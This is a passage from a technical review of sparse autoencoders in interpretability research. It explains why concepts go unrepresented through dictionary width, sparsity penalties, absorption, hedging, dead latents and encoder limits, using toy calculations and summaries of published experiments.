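| 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.015 | C | neither |

At λ = 1.5, a latent for C would add more penalty each time it fired than the error it removed. Learning C's direction therefore wouldn't reduce the loss, and the fourth latent goes to E. C is absent from the dictionary, just as E was without the penalty, but recovering it requires retraining with a lower penalty rather than adding latents. Someone who searched the trained dictionary for C and found nothing could easily conclude, wrongly, that the SAE was too narrow.

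At λ = 0.9, C lacks a latent because of both width and sparsity. C is worth a latent, but slightly less so than E, so it doesn't get one when there are only four. Either adding a fifth latent or lowering the penalty would give C a latent. But if the penalty is lowered to 0.5 with still only four latents, C's saving rises to 0.05 and E, which saves 0.017, loses its latent.

The two constraints favor different concepts. A limit on the number of latents favors concepts with a high frequency times squared strength, so a narrow dictionary is more likely to leave out rare concepts. With a limit on the average number of active latents, only squared strength matters, because a rare concept also uses little of the allowance. Strict sparsity is therefore more likely to leave out faint concepts, even common ones. Suppose an SAE can have any number of latents but an L0 of at most 0.36. Covering A, B,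 D and E uses 0.352, which leaves almost no room for C, although C occurs fifty times as often as E.

The type of penalty can also change which concept lacks a latent. A latent with cut-off c lowers the loss by pᵢ(sᵢ² − c²) under L0, but by only pᵢ(sᵢ − c)² under L1, because L1 shrinks the values it keeps. At a cut-off of 0.75 under L0, a latent for C lowers the loss by 0.044 and one for E by 0.017, so a four-latent SAE omits E. Under L1, the reductions are 0.006 and 0.010, so the SAE omits C.

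TopK does not penalise each activation, but it can have a similar effect. If C occurred only alongside two stronger concepts, its latent would never fire at k = 2 and would not reduce the loss. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritise features that stay the same across training runs, describes this problem in artificial data with a true sparsity of 8. The learned dictionary matched the true one best at k = 8, and setting k too low did more harm than setting it too high. According to the paper, a k that is too low forces the SAE to merge true features or leave some out.

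The assumption of one concept per latent also matters most for merging. At λ = 1.5, a fifth latent is useless under that assumption, but it could lower the loss by representing A and C together. If A and C are independent, they occur together in 2% of inputs. On those inputs, a single latent for the combination incurs no larger penalty than the latent for A and also removes C's error of 1. The average saving is 0.02, slightly more than E's 0.015, so this latent might even replace E's. It would still miss C whenever C occurs without A.

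### Concepts that need many latents

Counting concepts and latents is enough to judge whether a dictionary is wide enough only if each concept needs just one latent. The time of day, for example, could correspond to a position on a circle, which has two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call such multi-dimensional features "feature manifolds" and ask how many latents these manifolds would use.

They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slowly until dozens of latents covered the circle. In a real SAE, those latents would compete with latents for rare concepts. If A were a curved feature of this kind, an extra latent that removed 1% of A's 3.2 would lower the loss by 0.032, nearly twice as much as a latent for E would.

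Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when the feature has n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the SAE's width, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide would represent only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was curved and all the others were ordinary directions. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

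Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of the curved features. On artificial higher-dimensional spheres, where every point was the same distance from the origin, SAEs used at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature were stronger on some inputs than on others, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which would be about four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in real SAEs.

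The researchers also looked for signs of crowding in trained SAEs, since many latents on one low-dimensional curve should have nearly parallel decoder directions. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only a small share of latents had such a close neighbor. When they examined between 10 and 100 extreme cases in one of these SAEs, each latent's nearest neighbor never fired. An image model had more near-parallel pairs, but these could have been duplicates, and the paper leaves open whether trained SAEs show this crowding.

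### Sharing latents between concepts

Combinations of latents could also let a small dictionary represent more concepts. *A Geometric View* treats a concept as the set of inputs that contain it and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. A latent represents a concept perfectly if the two sets are the same. One latent can't match two different sets, so giving every concept its own perfect latent requires at least as many latents as concepts.

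One latent per concept is also enough if every concept meets the flat-boundary condition for ReLU latents. The proof assumes a finite number of concepts, each a closed and bounded set, which together cover all the data.

The requirement is much weaker if a concept can correspond to several latents firing together. With d latents and at most m of them per concept, the number of different combinations is

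d + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, m)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j latents out of d. This is an upper limit on the number of concepts that the dictionary can tell apart in this way. Using single latents and pairs, 1,414 latents provide enough combinations for a million concepts.

A dictionary can have enough combinations of latents without those combinations matching the right inputs. In the five-concept example, the latents for A, B, C and D form ten singles and pairs, but none helps with E because all four latents read zero along E's direction. According to the paper, its geometric results concern which latents could exist if the encoder were chosen freely, not which ones training finds. TopK also limits the usable combinations, because three latents can never fire together at k = 2, however wide the dictionary is.

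A concept represented by a combination may have no latent of its own, so a search through individual latents would miss it.

### Enough latents and still no recovery

Some concepts disappear even in wide SAEs. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rule out a shortage of latents by assuming at least as many latents as true features. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its decoder uses the same weights as its encoder. The features are independent, follow the same distribution, and are each absent with probability S. The network stores these features in a smaller number of dimensions, with overlapping directions arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons.

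Under these assumptions, the researchers conclude that the best latents read along the network's own feature directions and that any surplus latents stay at zero. The proof shows only that the loss has zero slope at this solution. The slope is zero at any smooth minimum, but it can also be zero at other points, so a better solution may exist.

Even with these latents, features can shrink or vanish. In one of the paper's examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in exactly opposite directions. Only their difference, 0.2, remains in the activation. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third feature vanishes even though it is strong and has a latent with the right direction.

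But the network lost this information before the SAE received the activation. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation as the actual strengths, so no method that uses only the activation could tell the two cases apart.

A second example in the paper combines two causes. Three directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore reproduce it exactly, so the loss of the third feature again comes from the network. A search for the best code would have recovered the second feature's remaining 0.2, but the single encoder pass gives its latent a pre-activation of zero. This is the amortisation gap, and adding another latent wouldn't close it because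 the second feature already has one.

These examples involve the capacity of the network, not the dictionary. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that the literature calls capacity. The formula for one of them, feature capacity, doesn't include dictionary width. It divides the fourth power of the length of a feature's direction vector by the sum of that vector's squared dot products with all feature vectors, including itself. In the first example, feature capacity is 1 for the feature with its own dimension and 1/2 for each feature in the opposite pair. In the second, it is 2/3 for all three features.

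Cui and colleagues show that full recovery is possible when features are extremely sparse. An input then almost never contains more than one feature, so a second feature is rarely present to cancel the first. The result also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, which excludes pairs like "dog" and "wolf" in the earlier example.

For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose a weighted SAE that multiplies the reconstruction error in each dimension by a separate weight, which could also change which concepts get a latent. In the five-concept example, a weight of 3 along E's direction would multiply its saving by 9, to 0.162, and put it ahead of C. However, the weights they use in their artificial data grow with each dimension's variance. A rare concept with its own dimension contributes little variance, so these weights would put E even further behind.

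All these derivations describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Most of the SAEs had 256 latents. None of the 200 recovered every feature, even though their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Although 256 latents were enough for one per feature, doubling the width to 512 at one penalty setting raised the share of features with a closely matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%, a larger improvement than any change in the penalty produced.

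## Absorption, merging and dead latents

The calculations so far mostly ignored which concepts occur together, but in real text many concepts always or often do. The word "short" always starts with S, and a text about a wolf is nearly always about an animal. An SAE can use such combinations to activate fewer latents or to represent more concepts with a narrow dictionary. When a feature is silent as a result, the silence has several causes at once.

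### A latent that skips "short"

The best-documented example comes from a spelling task in *A is for Absorption*. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to labelled examples) on the activations at the new word, then picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

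None of the SAEs matched the probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0.

In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires instead.

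Latent 1085 supplies the missing "starts with S" information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than zeroing any other latent. Removing the probe's direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test eliminated this effect.

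Chanin et al. describe this as absorption. The more specific latent adds the concept to the reconstruction, so there is no error like those from the silenced C and the missing E in the five-concept example.

### Why sparsity rewards the exception

The paper includes a short proof that absorption lowers the training loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for everything else specific to "short". These directions are orthonormal, and f₂ never occurs without f₁. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The specific latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

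| Input | General latent | Specific latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (another S word) | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but on "short" the latent values add up to 2 − δ. An L1 penalty therefore always favors more absorption.

This version of the proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which by itself lowers an L1 penalty. If the direction must have length 1, the specific latent must equal √(1 + δ²). The sum is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 without absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption. The incentive for full absorption is therefore still present, but about 40% smaller.

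An L0 penalty falls only when the exception is complete (δ = 1). The word "short" then needs one active latent instead of two, which lowers the penalty by λ each time "short" appears. Under TopK, the exception instead frees one of the k active slots for another latent.

Full absorption also removes the signal that a lower threshold might recover. At δ = 1, the general latent's pre-activation on "short" is (f₁ − f₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 0, the same as on a word without an S. If the threshold alone were suppressing the latent, its pre-activation on "short" would be higher than on such words but still below the threshold.

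Absorption can also be partial. Chanin et al. trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each got a clean latent. When one concept occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the more general one. The researchers then let the general concept vary in strength:

| General concept | Specific concept | General latent | Specific latent |
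|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent always adds about 0.78 of the general concept, and the general latent supplies the rest. In the last row nothing is left to supply, so the general latent is silent. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 would also silence it in the two rows above, where absorption has reduced the signal to 0.22 or less but not to zero. A lower threshold would help in those two rows.

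The team found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. The SAE had a k of 2 and was trained on data with 12 concepts. By the stated frequencies, an input contained 2.14 concepts on average, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent each. Absorbing the general concept reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE with a large enough k would also absorb.

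Absorption depends on sparsity, dictionary width and the data together. Training for sparsity favours absorption because it leaves fewer latents active. Because the hierarchy in the data is strict, the general latent can stay silent on "short" without adding reconstruction error. Absorption also requires a latent for "short", so wider SAEs can absorb more. When it occurs, the general latent's pre-activation is unusually low on one kind of input, while an active specific latent has a decoder direction that points partly towards the general concept.

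### Measuring absorption

Chanin et al. had to exclude feature splitting, a more harmless effect, before counting absorbed words. In feature splitting, a wider or sparser SAE divides a concept among several latents that each cover a recognizable part of it. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". The lowercase latent is correctly silent on "London", and this looks like a mistake only if the latent has a label such as "starts with L".

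To find such splits, the team trained probes on the best one, two, three or more latents for each letter. They counted an additional latent as part of the split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08 to the score, and each later one added less than 0.01. A latent for "short" adds very little to a detector for S because it covers only one word.

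Even an unlimited number of latents can't always isolate a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a combination of ReLU latents can do so only if no activation without the concept lies between activations that have it. According to the paper, this is a particular problem in hierarchies, where the latents have to separate a specific concept from the rest of the general concept it belongs to.

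The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. To find absorbed words, the team looked at words on which the probe recognized the letter but every latent in the split was silent. For each of these words, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to the model's answer. They counted the word as absorbed if the most influential latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

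Chanin et al. found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their metric an underestimate because it ignores general latents that still fire weakly and absorption spread across several specific latents. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to a later token. However, spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" starts with S in every text. Concepts such as deception have looser ties to more specific ones, so the first-letter rates may not carry over to them.

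Another way to look for hierarchies is to check whether one latent fires whenever another does. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this activation coverage and argues that it isn't enough to establish a hierarchy, because latents that fire very often would count as parents of many unrelated latents. Absorption can also make the test miss real hierarchies. Latent 6510 is off whenever "short" appears, so the test would reject a pair it should find.

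### When one general latent replaces several specific ones

Sparsity can also work against the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive when a single latent for "fruit" is cheaper than separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". They give the parent concept a direction v of length 1 and each child the direction v + αrᵢ. The directions rᵢ are what distinguishes the children. They have length 1 and are at right angles to v and to each other, and α sets how different the children are. An input with k children is then

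x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

Activating the k child latents reconstructs x exactly and costs λk under an L0 penalty. Activating one parent latent with the value k costs only λ but loses the part that distinguishes the children, an error of α²k. The parent latent is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which gives

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children, about 0.31 with five, and close to 0.25 with very many. With a single child, the parent latent is never favored. The more often children occur together, the less sparsity pressure it takes to lose them.

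The formula compares only two pure strategies, all children or only the parent. Zhang and colleagues also consider mixtures of a parent latent with latents for some of the rᵢ, and find that no such mixture beats both pure strategies at the same penalty. But a code can also use only some of the children, without the parent. With two children and α = 0.5, a single child latent with the value 1.8 leaves an error of 0.45. The parent latent leaves 0.5 for the same penalty, so it is never the best choice here. Once λ exceeds 0.45, the code with the lowest loss activates "apple" and silences "banana", even though the dictionary has a latent for "banana". This is ordinary suppression, whereas the formula would predict that the children merge into their parent.

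In the team's synthetic check, the switch to the parent latent came within about 5% of the predicted penalty in all 30 combinations of family size and α². The check calculated the loss for the same two strategies that the formula compares, so it confirms the algebra and the shortcut of using the most common k for a whole dataset, but provides little evidence about what an SAE learns. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, matched the prediction to within one step of k in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguishes the children.

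The prediction failed when tested on a real language model. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered it for an SAE trained on Pythia-160m, a small open model. They took 50 families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated the threshold for each. They expected families with a higher threshold to merge less, meaning that their members would less often share the same strongest latent. A correlation of −0.6 or lower would have counted as success, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to family size, since the members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance. After they corrected for family size, the correlation was close to zero, which neither contradicts nor supports the prediction.

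They then developed a different measure, based on how well decoder directions match the parent compared with the children. They settled every detail of the measure before applying it to new families, and found correlations in the predicted direction, −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families didn't show the same pattern. These results are reasonable evidence for some link between family structure and the dictionary, but they chose the measure after the first one had failed, used a different version for each layer, and tested only one model.

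Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" differently. In their usage, the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear, and they state that their theorem doesn't predict skipped words like "short". The missing "banana" latent in the pure parent strategy resembles C at a penalty of 1.5 in the five-concept example. The sparsity penalty kept it out of the dictionary, and adding latents wouldn't bring it back.

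### Merging in a narrow dictionary

When a dictionary really is too narrow, concepts without their own latent are partly mixed into the latents for other concepts. *Feature Hedging* studies this using an SAE with one latent and data with two concepts, each of strength 1. The first concept occurs in a quarter of all inputs. The second occurs in a fifth of those inputs and never without the first.

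A simplified calculation shows what the latent should learn. If we ignore the ReLU and let the decoder offset take care of the averages, the best direction is the one along which the activations vary most (the first principal component). The two concepts have variances of 0.1875 and 0.0475 and a covariance of 0.0375. Before scaling to length 1, the best direction is

f₁ + 0.25f₂

The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first, in both its encoder and decoder. The mixture represents neither concept cleanly, but it reduces the reconstruction error.

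The mixing disappears when the two concepts are uncorrelated, because their covariance is zero. When they occurred independently, the latent learned f₁ alone, and the offset learned 0.2f₂, the average amount of the missing concept.

When the two concepts are negatively correlated, the latent subtracts the second. Suppose the second concept occurs in 10% of the inputs with the first and 20% of those without it. The same calculation gives f₁ − 0.37f₂, and the trained SAE also learned a negative component. After scaling, the first concept raises the latent's reading by 0.94 and the second lowers it by 0.35, for a net increase of 0.59 when both are present. If the threshold lies between the readings for these two cases, the latent fires on the first concept alone but not on both together. The threshold produces the zero, but the underlying cause is that the second concept has no latent of its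 own.

More sparsity pressure doesn't generally prevent mixing. A stronger L1 penalty stopped it only when the correlation was positive and the second concept sometimes occurred alone, because the mixed latent then fired on additional inputs, which increased the L1 loss. In the strict hierarchy and with a negative correlation, mixing never makes the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

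To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also continued training an unmodified copy on the same text. If the old latents had been carrying pieces of concepts that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the remaining shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536. L0 mattered much less, though BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 showed somewhat more hedging.

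The test uses decoder directions because absorption would not change them. When a general latent stops firing on a word, its encoder changes but its decoder still represents the clean concept. Hedging changes both in the same way, so a hedging latent's encoder and decoder directions would still nearly agree. Zhang and colleagues overlook this when they rule out hedging in their SAE because its encoder and decoder directions have a median cosine similarity of 0.94.

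Width therefore affects the two problems in opposite ways. In a narrower SAE, fewer specific latents could absorb a general concept, but more concepts have to share a latent. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest, reduce absorption. But according to *Feature Hedging* they show more hedging, because each inner group of latents is in effect a very narrow SAE.

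### Merging when too few latents may fire

The same mixing can occur in an SAE that has a latent for every concept. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five concepts and five latents. Each concept occurs in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average, and one concept is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at this correct solution but had an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four concepts each picked up part of the concept they were correlated with. With negative correlations, these latents picked up a negative part instead.

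If a latent can't fire because other latents have already filled the limit on how many can be active, its concept is missing from the reconstruction. The latents that do fire can partly compensate by including in their own output what is usually missing when they are on. The offset can make this correction for uncorrelated concepts, but it isn't enough when a latent is correlated with the missing concept, because that latent fires when there is more or less of the concept than average.

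A larger experiment with 50 concepts, where an average input contained 11, shows how strong the incentive to mix concepts is. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would pick the wrong dictionary. Every latent in the trained SAE was mixed, whereas an SAE with an L0 of 18, which is too high, still had many correct latents.

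Here the sparsity setting and the correlations cause the mixing, and width plays no part. The decoder directions look much the same as in a dictionary that is too narrow, so inspecting them doesn't show whether to relax the sparsity setting or widen the dictionary.

*Sparse but Wrong* also proposes a way to find the right L0. For a batch of b inputs, the method takes the dot product of every input (minus the offset) with every decoder direction, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and uses the value at position n × b as a score. If n is well above the number of latents that should be active, this value usually comes from a latent whose concept is absent. The score should therefore be close to zero in a clean dictionary and is larger in a mixed one, where latents also respond to the other concepts they contain. In the data with 50 concepts, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

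The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that use a few latents at a time also did best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

That conclusion is less secure than the toy results. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and on Gemma the lowest score fell somewhere in a long, shallow stretch, so the researchers relied on the bend in the curve instead. They describe the score as a useful but imperfect guide, and it requires training SAEs at many settings. On the spelling task, single latents did best at lower values, with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The tests use different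 SAEs and combine different numbers of latents, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The best L0 for spelling also differed between letters, so a setting that suits most concepts may still be wrong for the one an auditor cares about.

### Latents that never fire

A dead latent is zero on every input in the evaluation data. It takes up a place in the dictionary without representing anything, so if 70% of an SAE's 32,000 latents are dead, the SAE can represent at most 9,600 concepts with one latent each. A latent that stops firing also stops learning, because its encoder no longer affects the reconstruction.

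Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked into why some networks produce far more dead latents than others. With identical settings, almost none died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The researchers found the cause in the average activation μ. If wᵢ is a latent's encoder direction and the biases start at zero, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

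aᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

A latent's pre-activation is the sum of a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on what the input contains. In some networks, a few dimensions have large and nearly constant values. If one of them is always around 1,000, an encoder weight of −0.01 lowers the pre-activation by 10 on every input. When the other dimensions vary by only about 1, they can't offset this, and the latent never fires. A weight of +0.01 raises the pre-activation by 10 instead, so the latent fires on every input.

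Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 inputs and randomly chosen directions, the share of latents whose pre-activation never rises above zero is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under TopK, latents can also die because they never rank among the k largest. The table shows the results of the two formulas for an untrained SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64.

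| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

The last column includes the latents that are never above zero. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for the first kind of death and 0.89 for the second.

Some dead latents recover during training. In artificial data with a γ of 20, those that were dead only because other latents outranked them recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of those other latents shrank. Those whose pre-activations were negative on every input recovered only after the SAE's offset had learned μ. When γ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps. Starting the offset at the average activation avoids the problem. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at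 the start from 98% to under 5%.

Centering also improved concept coverage more than extra width did. On ESM3, another protein model, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a centered start had a good detector (F1 above 0.7) for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an SAE with 8,192 latents and no centering had one for only 73. Someone might well have attributed the larger SAE's missing concepts to a lack of latents.

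Centering the activations alone doesn't prevent dead latents when almost all the variance lies in a few directions. In Evo1, a model of genomes, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of the latents were dead at the start even with centering. Rescaling the activations so that all components had equal variance solved this.

Language models are less affected. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Their analysis concentrates on TopK and doesn't explain latents that die during training because the sparsity penalty is too strong.

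A dead latent and a live but silent one look the same on any single input, and only many inputs can distinguish them. The distinction affects how to interpret the pre-activation. A live latent has learned its direction from data, so a raised pre-activation below the threshold may be a faint sign of its concept. If a latent has been dead since the start of training, its pre-activation is not evidence of any particular concept, because its direction is largely random.

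A working latent for a rare concept can be counted as dead because the evaluation text doesn't contain the concept. If a concept occurs once in ten million tokens on average, its latent has about a 90% chance of staying silent throughout an evaluation on one million tokens.

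## Experiments in which the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model's activation contains, so explaining why a latent is silent involves some guesswork. Researchers can avoid this by generating the activations themselves. They choose a set of concept directions, decide at random which concepts each input contains and how strongly, and add up the directions scaled by those strengths. After training an SAE on this data, they can compare its dictionary with the true directions and its latent values with the true strengths.

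They can also replace one part of the SAE at a time:

| Dictionary | One encoder pass | Search for the best code of each input |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | Measures what the encoder loses | Checks that the activation still contains the concepts |
| Learned directions | The SAE as trained | Measures what a better encoder could recover |

A concept is silent because of the dictionary if a search finds it with the true directions but not with the learned ones. If the search also finds it with the learned directions, the dictionary has a usable latent for the concept, but the encoder or its sparsity rule kept it from activating.

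Most of these studies score the codes with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each concept with one latent, correlate the latent's values with the concept's strengths across many inputs, and average over the pairs. A score of 1 means every latent follows its concept perfectly, apart from scale.

### What one encoder pass cannot do

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap can't be zero under superposition. The theorem assumes that there are more concepts than dimensions, that two or more concepts can be active at once, and that the concepts' directions would let a search recover every allowed combination. Under these assumptions, one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU can't recover all of the combinations exactly.

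The earlier example of three directions at 120° in a plane shows why, provided that an input contains at most two of the concepts. If the encoder uses the same directions, a concept of strength 1 gives its own latent a pre-activation of 1 and each of the others −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The code for a single concept is therefore correct. But the encoder is linear before the ReLU, so the pre-activations for two concepts are the sum of those for each concept alone. When two concepts of strength 1 occur together, each of their latents has a pre-activation of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

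The latents read pairs of concepts correctly only if the unwanted readings are exactly zero instead of negative. Each of the three latents would then respond only to its own concept, which requires three dimensions. The same argument is used in the general proof for any number of concepts.

The error can silence a latent. If the second concept has a strength of only 0.4, its latent's pre-activation is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A search would still find strengths of 1 and 0.4, because no other combination of one or two positive strengths gives the same activation.

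The theorem describes the worst case. It requires exact strengths for every allowed combination, so an encoder fails if it gets even one strength slightly wrong. It doesn't establish how often errors occur, or whether they silence latents or only shrink their values. The theorem is compatible with earlier proofs, noted by O'Neill and colleagues, that one-pass encoders work with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary.

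To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues used 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They first trained encoders directly on the true codes. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than an ordinary encoder. They then fixed the decoder at the true dictionary. Adding a hidden layer again improved results, by nearly 10%, and searching for the code separately for each input worked best. Neither experiment used a learned dictionary, so the differences come from the encoders.

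In the third test, the models also had to learn the dictionary. A search using the ordinary SAE's learned dictionary no longer had an advantage and scored about the same as the SAE itself. Sparse coding, which also searches during training and so learns a different dictionary, scored over 10% higher. A better encoder therefore helped mainly when the dictionary was already right.

According to the paper, the active strengths came from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU SAE needs a second latent per concept to represent those. With only 16 latents for 16 concepts, some of the apparent encoder error could be due to a lack of width, which may exaggerate the gap.

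### Swapping the encoder

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two parts separately at larger sizes, using data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. In the main comparison, each input had ten active concepts, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the models had 5,000 training examples.

For the search they used FISTA, a faster version of the step-by-step method that removed the false dog reading in the earlier example. For an activation y and a dictionary W, FISTA looks for the code h that minimises

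½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

FISTA is faster because each step carries over part of the previous change. A latent that drops to zero in one step can return in a later one, whereas an SAE encoder computes each latent only once.

FISTA also applies a cut-off, through its L1 penalty. With orthonormal directions, the team's λ of 0.1 would silence every occurrence of a concept weaker than 0.1, which is about a tenth of all occurrences in this data.

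The team trained SAEs, froze their decoders and replaced their encoders with FISTA. For comparison, they also ran FISTA with the true dictionary, and with a dictionary learned by alternating between running FISTA and updating the directions, a method they call DL-FISTA.

| Dictionary | How the code is computed | Approximate MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
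| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, but 0.3 with 10,000 concepts |
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or higher |

The last row shows that the activations contained enough information. Since FISTA did much worse with the SAE dictionaries, Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary, not the encoder, limits recovery. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones.

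The SAEs had as many latents as there were concepts, so they were wide enough to give each concept its own latent, but training didn't find the right directions.

At the larger sizes, a shortage of examples may explain part of this failure. With ten concepts active in each of 5,000 examples, each concept appears about 500 times if there are 100 concepts, but only about ten times if there are 5,000. When DL-FISTA had similarly scarce data in a smaller problem, with 100 concepts and 100 examples, its MCC was about 0.5, and it rose to 0.98 with 1,000 examples. The SAEs, however, still did poorly on 100 concepts with up to 100,000 examples. ReLU and TopK levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

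An appendix seems to contradict the paper's main conclusion with the claim that the encoder "remains the bottleneck" even when there are plenty of dimensions. But the experiment behind this claim compares complete SAEs with FISTA on the true dictionary and with DL-FISTA. The dictionaries differ as well as the encoders, so the comparison can't show which is responsible, and the encoder swap is the better test.

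The penalty in FISTA was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs, so the team repeated the test with other values of λ. At the best value, FISTA raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 concepts, which is still far below the score with the true dictionary.

### A good dictionary with silent latents

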